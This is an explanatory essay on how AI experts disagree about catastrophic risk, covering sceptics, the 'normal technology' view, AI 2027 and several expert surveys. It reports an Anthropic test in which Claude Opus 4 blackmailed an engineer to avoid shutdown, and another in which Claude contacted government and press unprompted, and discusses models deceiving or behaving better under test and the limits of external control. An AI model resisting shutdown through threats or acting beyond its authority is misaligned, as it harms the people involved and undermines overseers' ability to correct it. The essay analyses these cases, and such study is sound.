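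The claim supported a wider case against strict regulation, because it is harder to argue that anyone should be free to download a model if nobody can see how it works. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also argued that academic researchers depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that overbearing rules could let China take the lead.

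The firm's letter to the US president made the same claim, and its signers included LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the letter and called the black-box claim "clearly incorrect", but said he did not much care about it. Like Nanda, Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, contradicted the claim, saying in 2024 that "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed problems that were still open, which they would have had little reason to do if anyone had resolved the matter in 2023.

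Motives are a poor guide to who is right. An investor in open models has a reason to call the problem solved. Salvaggio thinks AI companies have the opposite incentive, because mystery makes their products seem more impressive. But he also observes that without the awe, a lack of control would just mean "a shoddy system", which most manufacturers would hesitate to advertise.

He usefully distinguishes opacity that nobody yet knows how to remove from secrecy that companies choose. Companies could publish their training data, the standards by which they select it and the hidden instructions they add to users' prompts. xAI used one such instruction to give its model Grok a distinctive character, telling it to challenge mainstream narratives where necessary. People outside the company could understand that by reading the instruction, without a breakthrough in interpretability.

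### Curves and film plots

Forecasts of catastrophe usually assume that AI will keep improving, and sceptics object that nobody knows why it has improved so far. Salvaggio quotes an interview in which Amodei was asked why adding computing power and data makes a system more intelligent. He replied that people could sense it from the data but had no satisfying explanation. Salvaggio thinks this answer turns a statistical trend into an article of faith.

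The objection is a good one against confident forecasts, especially since performance on particular tasks often follows no simple trend. But people who cannot explain a trend cannot say where it will stop, so the lack of a theory weakens a promise that AI will remain harmless as much as a prediction that it will become dangerous.

Bender complains that fiction prepares audiences to believe in thinking machines. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and a computer becomes sentient in a 1946 story by Murray Leinster. She writes that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines take advantage of their audiences' familiarity with such worlds. The chapter on doomers in *The AI Con* takes its title from "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that", which the computer HAL says in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

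This may well explain why the danger comes to mind so easily, but an idea can come from a film and still be true. The arguments about unknown aims and off-switches also do not depend on conscious, hateful machines like those in films.

Fiction may matter more as something that models learn from. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at an invented company, where e-mails revealed that an engineer planned to shut it down and implied that he was having an affair. The model could only blackmail him or accept the shutdown, and it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Salvaggio argues that the testers wrote the opening of a thriller and the model continued it. He is right that such a contrived test is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in real use.

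Salvaggio's explanation is close to one of Amodei's fears, that models may absorb expectations about rebellious AI from science fiction. They differ over whether it matters. Salvaggio stresses that the model makes no moral decision, but a model with access to e-mail can act out a story, and it makes little difference to the person who receives a blackmail threat whether the sender was imitating a character. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Salvaggio also describes, Claude was told to act boldly in service of its values and wrote to the government and a news organisation about a fictional fraud.

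### Hype and distraction

According to Scroll.in's summary of their argument, Bender and Hanna think that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse share a belief in the technology's almost supernatural powers. They argue that the quarrel between these groups dominates public debate, which helps the companies keep control of AI's future and makes the harm AI does now seem trivial. They also question the priorities of people who worry about humanity's future. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that such people ought to be building support for cutting carbon emissions, yet the result has been a rush towards larger models that use more energy. In May 2026 they devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), to Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat, which they called part of his "descent into doomerism".

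Warnings can be good advertising and still be correct, so the argument about hype is irrelevant to whether the danger is real. It also applies poorly to some of the people who give the warnings, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no model to sell and do not want anyone to build the systems they describe.

The claim about distraction is political, and some evidence supports it. In February 2024, after the inquiry that Andreessen Horowitz had written to, the Lords committee concluded that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee wanted more attention to near-term security and social risks, and it warned that large companies might capture their regulators. But it also wanted the government to do more to boost AI's opportunities, which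 is not what Bender and Hanna have in mind.

Some measures can serve both concerns. Salvaggio wants companies to disclose their training data so that outsiders can look for social bias. The same disclosure would help people find out whether a model has learned from stories about machines that blackmail their makers.

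## The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that machines will seize power but expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did. They gave the normal-technology view its name in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this will take neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. The view has become prominent. A team at University College London adopts it in a survey of experts, and Narayanan defended it in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show.

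Public debate tends to pit panic about rogue machines against utopian hype, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that both depend on broken metaphors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people by whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Heads of AI companies who promise a century of progress in a few years see the potential but overlook the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who think that society can be safe only if AI improves more slowly. Other people understand the obstacles well but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues say they take both seriously, but few people would admit to ignoring either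 one, so the scheme makes their own position look good.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, share the sceptics' distrust of test scores and their doubt that machines will suddenly take over. But they expect AI's abilities to keep growing, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they warn readers not to mistake them for sceptics. Some critics of AI dislike the change of tone. Watters (2026), for example, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education. Like those who see AI as dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor believe it could do grave harm and needs regulation. But they worry more about people and firms using AI for their own ends, and about the mass surveillance, inequality and concentrated power that could follow.

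### From invention to everyday use

The central distinction in their argument is between methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method. A product that uses one to draft contracts is an application, and adoption happens when lawyers change how they work to use it. Each step has its own pace, so rapid progress in methods does not make applications or adoption equally rapid.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists could hardly find its effect in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised work, hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons. They note that in August 2024, 40 per cent of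 American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. A year later they added that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out.

Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field. More recently, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal, and he thinks its effect on the economy has been. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), he relied on average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is what one would expect if AI is a normal technology, though the early stages of a much faster change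 might look the same.

Applications also take time to develop when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better driving producing more data and so further improvement, but this took over two decades because a car cannot crash a million times to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the gap between an impressive ability and a dependable product to explain why a high score on the bar exam is little evidence that a model can practise law.

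Opacity slows adoption further. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas that people could read. One reason was safety, because testers find it hard to anticipate how a complicated, unintelligible model will fail.

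The company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why careful institutions hesitate to use opaque models. But institutions do not always hesitate, since hospitals were already using this tool when outsiders discovered how badly it worked.

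### Control from outside

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the danger view that safety must come from inside the model. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A very capable system can do little damage if nobody gives it access to anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather stop AI systems from acquiring power, whereas many people who fear superintelligence assume that capable systems will acquire it anyway and so try to make sure that the systems' aims are good.

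A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills can give the agent access to invoices but not to salaries, a precaution that security engineers call least privilege. It can hold each payment for a day so that a person can reverse it. A separate program can halt everything if the total passes a limit, and auditors can check the records every month. The essay recommends all these kinds of safeguards, and none of them requires anyone to know what the agent's activations mean. A person doesn't have to approve every payment either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such approval usually becomes a formality, or makes the system so slow that a less safe competitor wins.

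They respond to the problem of opacity by arguing that people can limit a system, test it and hold its owners responsible without understanding how it works inside, as regulators do with some medicines. For some dangers, seeing inside would not help. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the person who asked for it is selling shoes or stealing passwords. That depends on what the person does with the e-mail, so even a perfect account of the model's mechanisms would not reveal it. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better protection.

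External control also depends on someone having a reason to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety and success went together among self-driving car companies. Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that with social media, it was hard to prove which harms the companies' recommendation algorithms had caused, competition pushed the companies away from safety, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

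"AI as Normal Technology" presents an AI whose own aims lead to catastrophe as the least worrying danger. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ran red lights or robbed the shop, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. A system has to prove itself in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones, so over-literal systems should fail early. This argument works well against a machine that lacks common sense, but it is much weaker against one that behaves better when it recognises a test, because good conduct in small jobs would be poor evidence of how it would behave in large ones.

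Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They would rely on several layers of defence and use AI to help detect deceit. They also point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, and that how useful this is depends partly on investment in interpretability. Their argument therefore depends less than Amodei's on understanding how models work, though it still requires some understanding if tests cannot be trusted.

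"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, and illustrates the term with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance. Research might similarly show that the risk of misalignment is zero, or it might show the opposite, and the label "speculative" doesn't indicate which is more likely. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as YR4 did while the odds stood at 2 per cent.

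### Resilience or restriction

If the danger lies mostly in how people use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, governments should prepare society to withstand misuse and accidents, an approach they call resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that too many people know how to build these models for restrictions to last. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies, and everyone who had relied on the restrictions would be exposed if a model leaked.

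Many of their proposals would be useful whichever view is correct, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. Others could do harm if their view is wrong. For example, they want open models to be widely available so that defenders have good tools and no company dominates, but they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They do not think multiplying the harm from a catastrophe by its probability can settle the matter, because they consider existing estimates of that probability to be guesses.

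Thompson disagrees with them on this point. He argues that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply by separating two arguments that readers had often merged. They argue that slow adoption limits how fast AI can change the economy, but does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use AI for hacking without first having to reorganise a business. Their argument about misuse is that defenders can benefit from the same tools as attackers and can block other steps in an attack. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, and suppliers can screen orders.

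Their historical evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, and they became standard tools for defence. But the adjustment was painful, and at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect AI's arrival to be smooth either, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids are among those at risk. They accept some restrictions, describing American export controls on chips as modest. They fear, though, that a government that really tried to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models and control what researchers publish.

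They admit that resilience is hard in practice because it requires many agencies to work together competently, and they do not think the United States government is known for this. If a government took their advice to reject restrictions but never built the defences, it would have neither protection. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that their case against restrictions does not apply to laws about the harm AI is doing now, such as deepfakes and damage to the environment.

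### The objection from autonomous agents

The main objection to the normal-technology view is that AI may be able to redesign workplaces and invent better versions of itself, which electricity and the internet could not do. An agent that learns a new job as well as a person could adapt itself to a company, so the company would not have to spend years adapting to it. If AI also took over AI research, each generation could build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

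Eli Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project described such a future in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They later answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that society can give speculative risks a low priority.

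Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove obstacles that lie outside the machine. An AI that invents a drug must still wait for trials on patients, and one that lacks permission to run a power station does not gain it by becoming more capable. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for software, where an AI can run many experiments without waiting for anyone. It also depends on people continuing to refuse permission when their competitors are granting it.

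The two groups also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* group, objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna brought human forecasting to its highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood the comparison, which was with people who use tools, including AI. That makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test, since every improvement in AI can also improve the performance of the people it is compared with. On persuasion, they do not count experiments in which a model talks people into giving money to charity, because people often do that voluntarily.

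Their treatment of self-improvement has changed. In September 2025 they said they seldom discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, and made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on its agenda. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

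### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025 members of both groups held a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted.

The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that the result would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed them within the next decade. This is a large concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because it specifies what would prove them wrong.

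The two groups agree more about safety than the titles of their essays suggest. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits and more openness from developers, and they agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

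The two sides still disagree about whether a laboratory can produce strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system could become that capable only through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The statement's three signatories from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. The two sides also disagree about whether external control would still work once strong AGI exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague accept that it can manage weaker systems, but they expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but would still rely mainly on limiting what a system can do.

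## The camps that surveys of experts have found

Amodei, Bender and Narayanan hold their views firmly enough to write books or long essays about them. Most AI researchers do not, and they may not divide along the same lines. Even the well-known names are far apart. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, and LeCun has put it below 1 per cent. To find out what lies behind such differences, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts which arguments about the danger they accepted and which they had heard of. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.)

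Field e-mailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. The recipients also included AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety.

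The respondents first rated how well they knew eight technical terms. They then rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read a short passage and rated the statements again. The statements came from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used Claude to extract the experts' objections and turned the nine leading ones into statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, regardless of its other abilities.

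The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading. The last three columns are average scores, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
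| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
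| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The column for safety researchers probably covers seven people. Field does not give the number, but every figure in the column is a multiple of one-seventh, after rounding (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.29 is 30/7). The figures in the industry column fit a group of fourteen equally well. In a group of seven, one person switching from "disagree" to "agree" would move the average by almost 0.3.

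Subject to that caution, the three groups' answers were surprisingly similar on whether advanced AIs will develop drives of their own. They differed much more on whether people could still switch such systems off. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* on much the same question.

### Tools and agents

Field then measured how closely the answers to each pair of statements were related, using the standard correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Field drew a network with a line between two beliefs wherever r was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

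Respondents' views formed two clusters, which treated AI as either a tool or an agent. In the tool cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. In the agent cluster, people who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Preferences about when to build AGI followed the same division. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning systems off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI gave it 1.8.

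Some of these answers should be expected to go together. A system without goals has no reason to resist being turned off, so anyone who accepts the tool statement has strong reason to accept the off-switch statement too. The cluster is therefore partly one belief worded in several ways. Still, the correlations support Field's suggestion that experts disagree about the danger partly because they imagine advanced AI differently.

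The clusters are groups of beliefs, however, not of people. The network has no rule for assigning a respondent to either side, so the survey does not show what share of experts is in each camp. The percentages in the table do not show this either, because the two sides overlap. For example, 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent think such risks are overstated. One of these beliefs is in the agent cluster and the other is in the tool cluster, but if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must hold both.

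Those respondents may have been consistent. A person can think that newspapers exaggerate a risk and that engineers should still take it seriously, as many people do with plane crashes. "Catastrophic risks" can also include disasters that don't involve a machine with aims of its own. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about the subject, one respondent named the idea that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, and instead listed fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more wars. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil AI. Both answers fit the normal-technology view, whose supporters can agree that AI is a tool and that researchers should worry about disasters. The nine statements do not separate these supporters into their own cluster.

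A much larger survey suggests that beliefs about AI do not always group together as they did in Field's. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and much less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). This resembles Field's split between agent and tool beliefs. But the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, whereas in Field's survey that wish went with the tool beliefs. The two surveys used different questions, and O’Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI.

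None of Field's statements is about whether engineers understand the systems they build. The survey therefore cannot show whether people in the agent cluster worry because the systems are opaque, as Amodei does, or would worry just as much about transparent ones.

### What familiarity explains

Field draws the boldest conclusion from respondents' familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, the argument about resources and survival. Of those familiar with it, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be tools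 without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Field infers that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, and calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated have an r of −0.23, which means they share about 5 per cent of their variation (the square of r). The strongest such correlation, between familiarity with the same term and the off-switch statement, is −0.30, or 9 per cent. Familiarity with the alignment problem itself was barely related to any of the five beliefs in the two clusters. Knowing the safety terms had almost no connection with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (r from −0.06 to 0.09).

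The gap over the off switch also depends on a few people. Overall, 35 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement, which fits the two groups' percentages only if a little under a quarter of respondents knew scalable oversight. That is around twenty people, of whom three or four agreed. Some of the twenty were probably safety researchers. If there were seven, none of them can have agreed, because their average on this statement was only 1.29. Leaving them out would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

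Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the terms makes people worry. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some take jobs where they use these terms every day. People can also know an argument without accepting it. Thorstad, for example, has written a detailed critique of the literature on instrumental convergence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments that prominent guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, offers another explanation for the split. It traces disputes about AI risk less to moral disagreement than to differences in how people expect AI to cause harm, what they forecast, and what they mean by intelligence and control.

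The most striking number in Field's abstract, that 21 per cent of experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, is wrong. The detailed results show that 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The remaining 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Most experts in the sample therefore lacked a working knowledge of a central argument for the danger view, but many were also unfamiliar with some machine learning terms. Just over 40 per cent, for example, had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical model found in textbooks. People can also hold the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name, since 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

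### Four passages and little change

If ignorance of the arguments explained the scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it. Field's survey included a small test of this. Software assigned each respondent at random to one of four passages:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarises the fear of misaligned AI
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that deals largely with other technologies
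- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a vivid account of the near future
- an article from the magazine WIRED about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. After the reading, they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that people may hold coherent worldviews they find hard to revise.

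The test was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks varied so much that chance alone would typically shift the average for a group of 22 by a quarter of a point, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Some respondents had specific objections to them, so they may have understood the arguments and still rejected them. One complained that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph, which is also Salvaggio's complaint about forecasts of ever more capable AI.

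### Five profiles

In 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published another survey in the *Journal of Risk Research*. It compared 2,352 AI scientists with members of the public and used latent profile analysis to sort the scientists into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report its main results.

Suppose each person scores AI's benefits and its risks from 1 to 7, and a researcher plots the two scores as a point on a chart. Latent profile analysis treats the points as several overlapping groups. A computer searches for the group centres and sizes that would make the actual scores most probable, then works out how likely each person is to belong to each group. Someone who gives both a 6 might have a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the group centred on high benefits and high risks. The groups are "latent", or hidden, because nobody has asked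 people which group they are in.

Bao, Calice and Brossard found five profiles. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier sorted what appears to be the same survey with a related method, latent class analysis, and also found five groups:

| Profile | Benefits seen | Risks seen | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article | Scientists, 2022 dissertation |
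|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
| Positive | High | Low | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

"Sceptical" here means sceptical of AI. These scientists see much risk and little benefit, whereas people who are sceptical of catastrophe think that others exaggerate the risk. According to the dissertation, the sceptical group was the most worried that AI would worsen discrimination by race, income and health, and the least satisfied with existing rules. They sound more like Bender than Yudkowsky, although Bender would reject the danger view.

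The ambivalent scientists shared many of these worries but expected AI to strengthen the economy and improve people's health. Even the positive group, which the dissertation calls supportive, tended to agree that AI applications will have unintended consequences. Its members gave that statement an average of 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the ambivalent group and 4.6 for the sceptical group.

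### Why two camps become five

Field looked for beliefs that go together, and Bao and colleagues looked for people who answer alike. These methods can give different pictures of the same opinions. Imagine 400 experts, with 100 in each of four groups: those who see high benefits and high risks, high benefits and low risks, low benefits and high risks, and low benefits and low risks. The correlation between benefits and risks would be zero, because knowing an expert's score on one would not help predict the other. A correlation network would therefore have no line between them, but an analysis that sorts people would find the four groups. In Bao's data, the correlation was also close to zero, with scientists' views of the benefits accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in their views of the risks.

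The surveys also asked different questions. Field's statements came from objections to the case for existential risk, so most of them divide people who accept that case from people who do not. None asks about AI's benefits, so Field could hardly have found an ambivalent group. Bao sorted scientists using eight items, which covered four benefits (a stronger economy, national security, better health and fighting terrorism) and four risks (inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs). None of these items concerned human extinction or machines with their own goals, so Bao could not have found a group that feared losing control of AI.

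The number and size of the groups also depend on researchers' choices. They run the analysis with two groups, then three, and so on. Since adding groups nearly always improves the fit, they use a score that penalises extra ones, and they consider whether the groups make sense. Bao chose five groups for both reasons. Some researchers also require a minimum size. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*, which sorted nurses by their attitudes to AI, treated it as a drawback of one solution that two of its groups were below 5 per cent of the sample. By that standard, the indifferent scientists in the 2025 article, about five people, would not count as a group.

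The two columns for scientists in the table show how much the method matters. The ambivalent share was nearly the same in both, but the sceptical share was more than twice as large in the dissertation as in the article, and the ambiguous share was less than a third as large. Latent class analysis works with categories, so Bao had first reduced a seven-point scale to three levels, with everything from "likely" to "certain" in the top one. Some answers may have counted as high in one analysis and middling in the other. The finding that many AI scientists see both large benefits and large risks is therefore more reliable than any count of the sceptics.

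The finding is also old. Bao surveyed authors at American institutions in March and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and only 8 per cent of those invited took part. Field's survey is more recent but had far fewer respondents, and their answers on whether AGI is too far away to worry about are likely to become outdated quickly.

Nor does ambivalence reveal which of the three positions a scientist holds. Amodei would probably count as ambivalent, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor.

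## How many experts fear catastrophe

Two large surveys of AI researchers asked different questions about catastrophe. In one, half of the respondents gave AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something comparable. In the other, only about 3 per cent named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. These results are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

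### Three wordings and two medians

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run its survey four times since 2016. In October 2023 it got replies from 2,778 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal published a final version in October 2025.

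Most respondents received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected people to survive but lose control of their future could therefore give a high probability. The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
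|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

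The second row is odd because the people asked about loss of control gave higher figures, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The same thing happened in 2022. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. The difference is probably because people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

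Other changes of wording can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be steadier, but wording affects their answers too. In the 2023 survey, the date by which they thought machines would probably outperform people at everything moved by almost 70 years when the question used the word "occupations" instead of "tasks".

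Almost everyone also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for that outcome was again 5 per cent. Although 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least 5 per cent.

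### Objections to asking at all

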